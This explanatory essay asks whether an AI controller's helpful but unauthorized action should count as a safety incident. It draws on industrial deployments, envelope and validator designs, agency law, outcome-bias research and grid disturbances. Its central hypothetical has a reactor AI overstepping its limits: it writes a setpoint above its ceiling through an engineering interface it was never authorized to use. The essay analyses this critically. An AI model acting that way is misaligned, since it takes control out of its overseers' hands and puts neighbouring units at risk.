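# Should a control system's helpful but unauthorized action count as a safety incident?

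## Industrial control, AI controllers and incident records

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes such as chemical plants, water works and power grids. Much of it runs automatically, with a controller reading a temperature or a flow and moving a valve in response. People decide beforehand what the controller may do and within which limits. A controller may exceed those limits and still produce a good result, such as preventing a costly shutdown. Should the plant then record and handle the event as a safety incident, as it would a leak or a fire?

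People who judge the action by its result would say there was no incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. Others would count it as an incident because the controller did something that nobody had allowed, and the plant's managers now know less than they thought about what it will do next.

The two answers conflict in this invented example. A supervisory AI controls the flow of water that cools a chemical reactor, and is authorized to set it between 80 and 100 cubic metres an hour. An alarm sounds at 150 °C, and at 160 °C the reactor shuts down automatically, which engineers call a trip. The reactor is at 156 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute, so the trip is four minutes away. The AI sets the flow to 115 through an engineering interface that someone left open. The temperature peaks at 158 °C, and the plant avoids a trip that would have cost $400,000. A neighbouring unit on the same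 water main loses 12% of its cooling for nine minutes, with no consequences.

The AI's operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions for which the plant approved it, including the range from 80 to 100. Writing 115 was a departure, which is any action outside the envelope, the specification or the permission given, whatever its result.

### Control loops, layers and the safety system

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses an algorithm and a setpoint, or target value, to calculate a correction, then sends a command to an actuator such as a valve. In the reactor, a meter measures the cooling-water flow. If the setpoint is 90 and the meter reads 87, the controller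 opens the valve a little further, but nothing in the loop represents why 90 was chosen.

Control loops are often nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. In the reactor, a slower temperature loop sets a target for flow, and a faster loop moves the valve to reach that target. The supervisory AI therefore only changes a setpoint, and an ordinary flow controller moves the valve, just as it would if an engineer had typed 115.

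Engineers picture the whole system as layers. Field devices, such as sensors and valves, are at the bottom. Local controllers sit above them and run the individual control loops. The next layer is supervisory control. On a single site, this is usually a distributed control system, in which a central controller sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects data from them. Power grids and pipelines use a similar system, called SCADA, to supervise equipment spread over long distances. The company's business networks form the top layers.

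Operators and engineers use screens that NIST calls human-machine interfaces to monitor the process and change setpoints, control algorithms and other parameters. The reactor's AI could get past its limit of 100 through the engineering interface, which doesn't enforce that limit. A limit on the AI's normal channel restrains it only if every other path to the same setpoint enforces the limit too.

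A separate safety instrumented system trips the reactor at 160 °C. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is designed to bring the process to a safe state when a variable crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a fault in one would not disable the other, though NIST notes that some modern versions exchange data with the control system. The AI in the example does not interfere with the safety system, so the reactor would still have tripped at 160 °C if the extra water had failed to slow the heating.

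The plant relies on a person between the alarm and the trip. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but grants that some control tasks are too fast for people to perform reliably. Four minutes may be enough for an operator who understands what is going on, but may not be during an alarm flood, when many alarms go off in quick succession. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Detection to Action* that these floods can overwhelm the people reading the alarms. Much of the commercial case for putting AI in control rooms rests on such situations.

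### What AI does in plants in 2025 and 2026

The most cautious deployments only give advice. Evonik, a German chemical company, described one in its magazine in November 2026. Evonik Oxeno uses a system named COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, where its tasks include producing 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. The engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models and trained fast AI models on the results, which cut hours of calculation to seconds. COMPAS shows the recommended way to run the plant on a dashboard, but it cannot change the plant's controls itself, so the operator decides. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. The saving seems to come partly from running closer to the quality limits, since such plants often stay well inside them to be safe.

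Closed-loop systems can act without an operator's approval because their output goes straight to the equipment. The best-documented case is a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the tower steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company and its supplier Yokogawa trained an AI on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and trained it further where they could not easily explain what it did. For six months after that, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

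The AI got direct control only after that. In early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year it used about 40% less steam than manual control had. It has now run for more than four years, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* presents it as an ordinary part of the plant's operations. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limit what it can do, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain active, and operators can switch it off.

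Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating agents of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), early results showed that the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The announcement also includes Yokogawa's definition of autonomous control AI, under which the software can handle, "to a certain extent, situations that it has not previously encountered". Customers pay for that ability, but it also makes it harder to list in advance everything the controller might do.

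Closed-loop control is spreading to jobs more like the one in the reactor example. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026* (2026), a refining trade publication, carries a vendor's account of agents that write new setpoints every few minutes within safety and equipment constraints. Outside the process industries, Google has put AI in control of data-centre cooling. Honeywell's Experion Cognition goes beyond optimization to handling abnormal situations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents resolve these situations on the operator's behalf. Exceeding a limit seldom brings much benefit when a controller is trimming steam during normal operation, but a controller that handles upsets will meet cases like the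 reactor at 156 °C, where there is no good option within the permitted range.

Guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, places language models mainly in business networks and predictive models in the layers nearer the physical process. A systems integrator interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026) saw more near-term promise in autonomous control AI than in generative AI. Vendors are still adding agents to the surrounding software. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Emerson, an automation company, is building agentic features into its chemical process software.

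In research, language models already issue control commands to simulated plants. *From Detection to Action* describes the more developed system. When a fault occurs, one group of agents plans a recovery and proposes commands or new setpoints. Other parts of the system test the proposal in a simulation and use fixed rules to check it against the plant's interlocks, its operating envelope and the physics of the process. If the proposal fails, the agents try again. If they don't find an acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues tested the design on simulations of a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, and the agents found valid recoveries quickly enough for both processes. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports a simpler trial, in which agents tracked a single setpoint and handled faults defined by abstract diagrams instead of real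 plant data.

The 2026 experiments used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, small models that were already dated, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The obstacles that Vyas and colleagues found in earlier work have more to do with plant engineering. Documentation is scattered, and few systems check an action before carrying it out or leave a trail for auditors. In the reactor example, their validator would have rejected a flow of 115 because it lies outside the envelope. Unless the agents found some other remedy within four minutes, the reactor would have tripped and the plant would have lost $400,000. A design like this enforces the limit in advance, so no one has to judge afterwards whether breaking it was a good idea.

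A brief search of the web and news coverage found no publicly documented case of an AI in an industrial plant taking a helpful but unauthorized action. The account of the ENEOS tower mentions no unauthorized action and no model-related problems in four years.

This is weak evidence that such things do not happen. Nearly everything public about these deployments comes from the companies that sell or run them, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. A helpful departure also leaves no damage for an outside investigator to find. If the plant's own rules count only harmful events as incidents, the only record of the departure may be a line in a control-system log.

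### What incident records are for

Whether that gap matters depends on what a plant's records are for. The most obvious use is learning from events. An investigator would want to know why the reactor reached 156 °C, whether 100 cubic metres an hour is too low a ceiling, and how the AI came to have a working path through an engineering interface. The answers would be just as useful if the reactor had tripped, but they might be easier to get after a good outcome, with the equipment intact and nobody hurt.

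Records also let a plant warn others. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Three of the ten concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In the reactor example, the first affected party is the neighbouring unit, which lost 12% of its cooling. Unless someone tells its operators why, they may spend a day looking for a blocked pipe. Other plants that run the same AI would want to know about the open interface, since they may have one too.

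Accountability needs a record of who did what, and an AI makes that harder to establish. When an AI writes to a controller through an engineering interface, the change can look like the work of whichever engineer last logged in. CISA and its Australian counterpart therefore advise operators to log an AI's decisions under its own identity, so that auditors and forensic investigators can trace them. Senior executives are responsible too. NIST's guide to OT security has them accept "complete responsibility and accountability" for safety incidents that result from cyber incidents, and they can hardly do so for an event that was never recorded as an incident.

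The remaining use is sanction, and the old categories fit a controller badly because nobody can fine or dismiss it. The plant can withdraw the AI's permission to write setpoints, discipline whoever left the interface open, or make a claim against the vendor, and a regulator may also have its own penalties. Most of these fall on people who did not know the AI would write 115. An investigator often needs their accounts, and the prospect of punishment gives them a reason to say nothing, especially when the temperature came down and no one else noticed.

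## What makes a control action unauthorized

The reactor's AI might have violated any of five standards when it set the flow to 115 cubic metres an hour. Access permissions determine which systems and channels the AI may use. The operating envelope limits the flow to between 80 and 100 cubic metres an hour. Written procedure requires certain steps, such as telling an operator before changing the flow during an alarm. The other two standards are the designers' intent in choosing the limits and the owner's goals, chiefly to make the product cheaply without hurting anyone.

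Most actions satisfy all five or violate several at once, so people seldom need to tell them apart. Each row below changes the example slightly so that the AI violates only one of the five. Assume that the procedure requires notifying the operator, and that the designers set the ceiling at 100 to protect the neighbouring unit's water.

| What the AI does | What it violates |
|---|---|
| Gives notice and raises the flow to 98, but through the engineering interface | Access permissions |
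| Gives notice and sets 115 through its own channel, where a software update has removed the limit, while the neighbouring unit is shut down | Operating envelope |
| Raises the flow to 98 through its own channel without telling the operator | Written procedure |
| Holds the flow at 80 for weeks to run the reactor hotter and get more product, though the designers meant 80 for start-up only | Designers' intent |
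| Gives notice and stays at 100, and the reactor trips at a cost of $400,000 | Owner's goals |

In the original event, the AI went outside its operating envelope. It also exceeded its access permissions, because it could reach the engineering interface but nobody had authorized it to do so. If it gave no notice, it broke procedure as well. Although the owner avoided a $400,000 loss, the action went against the designers' intent because the neighbouring unit lost 12% of its cooling.

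"Unauthorized" fits best when an action breaks access permissions, the envelope or written procedure, because someone with power over the equipment has used these to approve some actions and not others. Designers' intent is more useful for interpreting an unclearly worded limit, since designers may work for a vendor and have no say in how the plant shares its water. The owner's goals make a poor test. If serving them were enough, the system would be authorized to exceed the ceiling of 100 whenever doing so was profitable.

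One argument for treating the action as authorized is that the owner set the ceiling to serve those goals and would presumably rather keep the $400,000. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives this argument some support. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal (the person it acts for) has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. A controller is not an agent in this sense, because the relationship holds between persons. Even as an analogy, the test does little to show that the AI had authority, since the owner communicated a maximum of 100. The Restatement also requires agents to act only within their authority, and its wording of that duty makes no exception for acts that turn out well.

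### Unexpected, incorrect and malfunctioning

An action can surprise a system's operators and still be authorized. Google's data-centre cooling AI learned to make colder water than usual in winter, which cut the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, quote an operator who found this amazing. The AI chose only among actions that met its safety constraints, so the colder water was within its approved range, even though people had not been using that part of the range.

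Some authorized actions look like breaches. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that ran the cooling plants of two large facilities. At times the water in the main supply pipe could not exceed 45°F. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The AI set the chiller to 47°F and got 45°F. This was authorized, because the limit applied to the main supply and the AI could set the chillers anywhere from 40 to 52°F. But anyone who compared the setpoint with the limit would have logged a violation.

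An authorized action can still be incorrect. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could choose only from a list of approved actions, and software screened each choice. In five of the 13 test scenarios, the ordinary controls would have coped unaided, so the right response was to do nothing. The models sometimes intervened anyway, which they were authorized to do.

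A malfunction occurs when equipment or software fails to do what its settings require. If the AI sets the flow to 95 and the valve sticks at 115, the flow is outside the envelope although no one chose that. The AI in the reactor example, by contrast, may have worked exactly as its training shaped it to, so a maintenance team that looked only for faults could inspect every component and find nothing wrong.

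### How engineers build an envelope

Google's controller is an early example of an envelope for an AI with direct control. In 2016 Google and DeepMind introduced a system that only recommended actions, but operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. The 2018 version carried out actions itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence.

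The data-centre operators had defined those constraints. When a command arrived from the cloud, the local control system checked it again against its own set. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. A similar local check on the reactor's flow controller would have blocked 115 whichever interface it came through.

Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, even though the engineers had deliberately kept the AI to a narrow operating range. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. An action outside the permitted range in 2018 could become routine a few years later without any change in the physics, so an investigator needs to know what range was in force when the action occurred.

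The plants that Luo and colleagues worked on were harder to control because they had several chillers and the demand for cooling changed as people came and went. Their AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software can guarantee a limit on actions by blocking any command that would break it, but it can only predict whether a limit on sensor readings will hold, because the weather and the building also affect the temperature.

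To make that prediction, the AI used ten neural networks and treated disagreement among them as a reason for caution. It kept an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average predicted reading, σ is the standard deviation across the networks, u is the limit and α is a caution factor, which the engineers set to 1. For example, if the limit is 45°F, the average prediction is 44.2°F and the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the total is 44.7°F and the action stays available. If the standard deviation is 1°F instead, the total is 45.2°F and the AI discards the action.

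The reactor has both a limit on commands, the flow ceiling of 100, and a limit on results, the alarm at 150 °C. When the temperature passes 150 °C, the AI may have done nothing forbidden, but a command of 115 is itself forbidden. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations of the limits on results and automatically returned control to the conventional system if a violation grew too large.

The limits were hard to write down. Facility managers could judge whether a given situation broke a rule, but they could not list every rule in advance, and nobody had asked them to be so exact before. Some constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, in which case it also handed back control. The engineers found that the conventional controller was doing things the AI's constraints forbade, and they relaxed some of those constraints. The conventional controller also broke some of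 the limits on results, because people had set them too tightly. A breach of newly written limits may therefore be evidence that the limits are wrong.

The AI saved 9% and 13% of energy in three-month tests at the two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that evidence from deployments still lags behind the algorithms. But *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, describes how the data-centre company Equinix lets its AI make small airflow changes within guardrails.

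Permission can also grow in stages. The plan in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre liquid cooling, includes a "shadow mode" in which the AI reads live data and computes actions that the system only logs. The next stage is supervised control of non-critical equipment. Until someone approves that stage, even a perfect command from the AI would be unauthorized if it reached the equipment.

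Recent work with language models adds more kinds of limit. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant, and the agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 live runs. Every command went through a single program that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint in that run, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed anything. The program also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and imposed a wait between changes. Under rules like these, a jump from 80 to 100 in the reactor could be a departure even though both values are in range. The program recorded refused commands as well as accepted ones, so operators could see attempted departures that never reached a valve.

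Simulation can form part of the envelope too. In Alhazmi's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a validator checks each setpoint that a language model proposes before it is released. The validator simulates six hours of operation with and without the proposed action. It rejects the action if it would bring the temperature within 3 °C of the trip and doing nothing would leave at least 1 °C more room.

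The reactor's AI would pass that temperature test. A flow of 115 leaves a margin of only 2 °C, but doing nothing leads to a trip. However, Alhazmi's validator also enforces fixed bounds on setpoints. A fixed bound is useful here because a simulation of the reactor alone would not include the cooling that the neighbouring unit lost.

### Where the permission is unclear

Engineers sometimes agree on a limit but never put it into the software. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a machine for depositing thin films. The control software bounds the agent "by construction rather than by instruction", but several rules exist only as project policy. One limits how fast the power may rise, though no interlock would stop the agent from raising it too fast. Another requires a person to authorize any new pair of materials.

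A control action that exceeds a limit set by the people in charge is unauthorized even if the code omits that limit. Agency law complicates this, because an agent's authority depends on what the principal communicated, and a rule that nobody passed on can hardly narrow it. A plant should probably record the departure from the limit and attribute the fault to whoever left the limit out of the code.

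Other specifications do not cover the situation. The reactor's specification gives a range for the flow but might not limit how often the AI swings from one end to the other. If the envelope is a list of permitted actions, as in Alhazmi's design, anything missing from it is forbidden, whereas a list of prohibitions allows whatever it omits. The experience of Luo and colleagues suggests that a list of prohibitions would omit a great deal. For hazardous equipment, a list of permissions is the better default, although it will block some good actions that nobody thought of.

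An action may be unauthorized even if its value is within the approved range. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the neighbouring unit were close to a trip, a flow of 100 could fall outside what the plant had approved, because the engineers who approved 100 may have assumed that the neighbour was running normally.

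Two people with authority can also disagree. Suppose the reactor's supervisor orders a flow of 110 while the neighbouring unit's supervisor orders the AI to stay at 100. Joo and Kim's rule about recent human changes settles conflicts between a person and an AI, but not between two people. The Restatement requires an agent who acts between several principals to deal fairly with each and tell each the relevant facts, so the AI should at least alert both supervisors. The plant should decide beforehand who allocates water from the shared main. If it has not, 110 remains unauthorized, because the reactor's supervisor cannot authorize a reduction in the neighbouring unit's cooling.

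Approval can also come after the event. Suppose the plant manager reads the log the next morning and signs off on 115. Lawyers call this ratification, and the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as though the agent had had authority at the time. Ratification changes the legal consequences of the act, but the act was still unauthorized when it happened.

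US federal purchasing rules show how an organization can accept a helpful unauthorized act without encouraging more. FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026) covers agreements made by officials who lacked the authority. A senior official with the power to make such a contract may ratify one only if the government has benefited or will benefit, the contract would otherwise have been proper, the price is fair, and the money was available at the time. Agencies must try to prevent the need for ratification, and may not use the procedure in a way that encourages unauthorized commitments.

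A shift manager who lacked the authority to raise the ceiling to 115 beforehand should not be able to approve the increase afterwards. If raising it requires management of change, the formal review of alterations to equipment and limits, a signature the next morning does not replace that review. The approver also needs a full account of what happened, including the neighbour's nine minutes of reduced cooling. Accepting that afternoon's action does not raise the limit for later ones.

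Later approval should not change how the plant classifies the event. Managers will readily approve an unauthorized action that saved $400,000, but few would approve the same command if the neighbouring unit had overheated. If later approval could make an action authorized from the start, authorization would again depend on the outcome.

Someone may read a general instruction such as "keep the plant safe" as permission for whatever safety seems to need. The law partly supports this reading. According to Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, authority extends to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose unless there are clear signs that it was meant to be limited. In an example from an Open Casebook textbook, a mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes can use a socket wrench without asking, but the request does not authorize setting up a research laboratory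 for new braking technology.

For the reactor's AI, "keep the plant safe" plausibly covers raising the flow to 100 and warning the operator. It does not cover raising the flow to 115, because a stated maximum is about as clear a limit on the AI's authority as an owner can give. The instruction also does little to justify the extra water, which mainly protected production because the safety system was still in place. Alhazmi notes that shutdowns carry their own risks, but the plant's engineers accepted those risks when they set the trip. Human operators who are allowed to break rules in an emergency normally have that permission in writing, and the AI had no comparable permission.

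### The Blue Cut fire

The reactor's AI did something nobody had permitted, with a good result. In Southern California on 16 August 2016, automation did roughly the opposite, taking a permitted action that had a bad result. The Blue Cut fire had started that morning near a major group of power lines, and at 11:45 it caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should have. The fault itself did not disconnect any solar plants, but the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power.

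The inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, caused the loss. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, divides the loss into three rounded amounts in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). About 700 megawatts tripped because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, had fallen below 57, though it never went below 59.867. The fault had briefly distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, too soon for the distortion to pass.

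Those settings existed because manufacturers misread NERC's standard. The standard required generators to stay connected within a certain range of frequencies and allowed them to trip outside it if their equipment needed protection. But a table in the standard had the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz, and manufacturers took this to mean that generators had to trip.

The trips that disconnected 700 megawatts are better described as incorrect than unauthorized. The inverters used no forbidden channel and followed their approved settings. The trips could be read as unauthorized because the true frequency was well inside the region where the standard required the inverters to stay connected. But a controller can act only on what it measures, and on that reading every sensor error that led to a wrong action would also be a breach of authority. No component had to break for the trips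 to happen. Grid rules have a separate term, misoperation, for protection systems that fail to operate as intended.

Another 450 megawatts or so was lost because inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, then took about two minutes to return to full output. Their authority to do this was in dispute. Some connection agreements allowed inverters to pause during a fault, while NERC thought its standard might need to forbid this. Electrical codes also required equipment to be certified under rules for small generators on local networks, which conflicted with NERC's standard for the main grid, so an owner who followed the code could end up in conflict with NERC. The remaining 100 megawatts tripped on excess current for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found, so nobody could say which category those trips belonged in.

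A log of unauthorized actions would therefore have missed most of the loss, even though the grid needed that power and the operators needed to know why it was lost. One manufacturer and the grid operator then changed what the inverters were permitted to do, agreeing on a five-second delay before a low-frequency trip so that a distorted wave had time to settle. Related problems have continued in the western grid. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* examines four disturbances from 2024, and in all four the protection systems had cleared the original fault correctly. The largest of the three losses it lists for March and May was 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power.

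## What makes a control action beneficial

The reactor's AI set the flow to 115 cubic metres an hour, which prevented a trip that would have cost the plant $400,000. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on who gained, over what period, and what would have happened otherwise. It also depends on whether people judge the action by what the AI could have known when the temperature was 156 °C or by what everyone learned later.

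### The $400,000 saving

The extra water benefited the owner but reduced the neighbouring unit's cooling for nine minutes. That put the neighbouring unit at risk, though the accounts would show no cost because nothing went wrong. Suppose the weaker cooling created a 5% chance of a trip that would cost $2 million. The expected cost is $100,000, which reduces the net saving from $400,000 to $300,000. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $400,000 and the saving disappears. Nobody at the plant knows which probability is closer to the truth, because nobody needed to estimate the risk as long as the flow stayed below 100.

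The owner saved the money that afternoon, but the extra water did not fix whatever was warming the reactor. If scale was building up in the cooling jacket, a trip would have given the maintenance crew a chance to find it. Keeping the reactor running might lead to a longer shutdown a month later, in which case the AI only postponed the cost.

The $400,000 figure is also correct only if a trip was the only alternative to a flow of 115. The AI could have raised the flow to 100 and called the operator, who might have cut the feed to the reactor or asked the neighbour's supervisor for more water. If that would have kept the temperature below 160 °C, a permitted action would have saved as much as the departure did. Engineers can estimate this afterwards by simulating the alternatives.

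The safety benefit is doubtful because the trip would itself have brought the reactor to a safe state. Avoiding the trip arguably gave a small gain, since safety systems occasionally fail when needed. If this one fails once in 1,000 demands, avoiding a demand removed a 0.1% chance that the reactor would keep heating past 160 °C. But the AI achieved that reduction by taking cooling from the neighbouring unit, and without a study of that unit, nobody can tell whether the combined risk rose or fell. It is fair to claim that the action saved money, but not that it improved safety.

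### Good results and good decisions

A decision is good if it was sensible given what the decision-maker could know about the stakes and the odds. A bad decision can still have a good result, and the reverse. If the AI had no readings from the neighbouring unit, it was lucky that the unit had cooling to spare. An operator who did not know the unit's condition and let the reactor trip might have made the better decision, even though the trip would have cost $400,000.

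Some invented odds show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that raising the flow to 115 saves $400,000 in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other case the neighbour overheats and the loss is $60 million. The expected value, or average result per use, is:

0.99 × $400,000 − 0.01 × $60,000,000 = $396,000 − $600,000 = −$204,000

A plant that followed this policy would lose money on average, but its operators might not find out for a long time. Over 50 uses, the average result is a loss of $10.2 million. However, the chance that all 50 uses pass without the big loss is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%, and in that case the plant would have saved $20 million.

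| True chance of the $60 million loss | Average result per use | Chance that 50 uses pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$339,600 | 95.1% |
| 0.66% | about $0 | 71.8% |
| 1% | −$204,000 | 60.5% |
| 5% | −$2,620,000 | 7.7% |

A manager with 50 harmless uses on record can nearly rule out the bottom row, but not the one above it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 50 harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20, so the manager can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5.8%. But the policy starts losing money at 0.66%, and the plant would need about 450 harmless uses in a row to lower the bound to that level. A single harmless use, which is all the reactor example has, excludes only failure rates above 95%.

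Fifty successes are still some evidence. If the manager began by thinking that rates of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely, the clean record should lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 39%. This assumes that the 50 uses were a fair sample of the conditions the plant will meet. If the neighbour was running at half load every time, the manager can learn almost nothing from the record about a day when it is running at full load. People inside an organization rarely do these sums, and after a run of successes they can come to believe that a risky habit is safe.

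### Outcome bias

People judge the same decision more kindly when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this in five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

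Across pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and the other was unsure, yet those seven also tended to rate the successful versions higher.

Readers of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told. For their third study, Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and 40 people rated the choices from −30 to 30. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. His choice to gamble got an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected the ratings. When the man took the sure $200, his choice averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Control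 room operators seldom learn what the rejected option would have done. If the AI had stayed at 100 and let the reactor trip, nobody would have seen what 115 would have done to the neighbour.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and copy it. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Among the 44 participants who thought the outcome should not count, the gap was still 0.64.

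The replication differs from the original in how few people held that view. Most of the online participants thought the outcome should count, so the effect reflected their principles more than a mistake. Neither experiment had a group who read the case without learning how it ended, so the results cannot separate extra credit for success from extra blame for failure. This second limit matters more for helpful departures, because an investigator of the reactor event would mainly need to worry about the extra credit.

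Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) asked 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments to judge four weather decisions, such as continuing an approach when the radar showed heavy rain ahead. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports that the pilots rated a decision as better and less risky when the flight ended well, and said they would be more likely to make it themselves. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command were as biased as those with fewer. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, found that pilots judged close calls much as they judged good outcomes. These surveys used imagined flights, though, and an accident board with weeks to work and full data may do better.

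A plant can work around the bias by giving the reviewer only the log up to the moment when the AI wrote 115, and revealing the result after the reviewer has rated the decision. Aiyer and colleagues mention earlier work in which people showed less bias if they first considered what the decision-maker had intended.

Results can be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often knows less than the person who decided, so a good result is a reason to think that the person had good grounds. This argument has some force for an AI whose inner workings nobody can read. The AI may have detected from the pressure in the water main that the neighbour could spare the flow. Engineers can check which readings the AI received, and once they know that, the result adds little to their assessment of the decision.

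Philosophers call a related problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. Nagel imagined a driver who had neglected to have his brakes checked and killed a child who ran into the road. People blame an equally careless driver far less if no child runs into the road, though neither driver controls whether one does. Some philosophers think the extra blame is a mistake, while others hold that people are responsible for what they cause, even when luck plays a part.

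At the plant, moral luck matters mostly for judging whoever left the engineering interface open. That person was just as careless whether or not the neighbour overheated, and managers have to decide whether the discipline should be the same. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish by results, because serious harm is often a sign of serious negligence. The case for judging the AI's command by its result is weaker, because the plant needs to decide whether to permit the command again, and even someone who accepts moral luck has no reason to expect the same luck next time.

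### Data centres in northern Virginia

In northern Virginia, automation protected its owners at the expense of the grid they shared. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that equipment at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it, as it would after a temporary fault. This fault was permanent, so the attempts led to six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection cleared all six correctly.

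About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid anyway. The data centres' own controls, not the utility, moved it to backup power, because servers and their cooling equipment tolerate voltage dips badly. Batteries or flywheels take over at once when the voltage drops. A battery system normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some sites also had a scheme that counted dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moved the load to backup and kept it there until a person switched it back. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this philosophy "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

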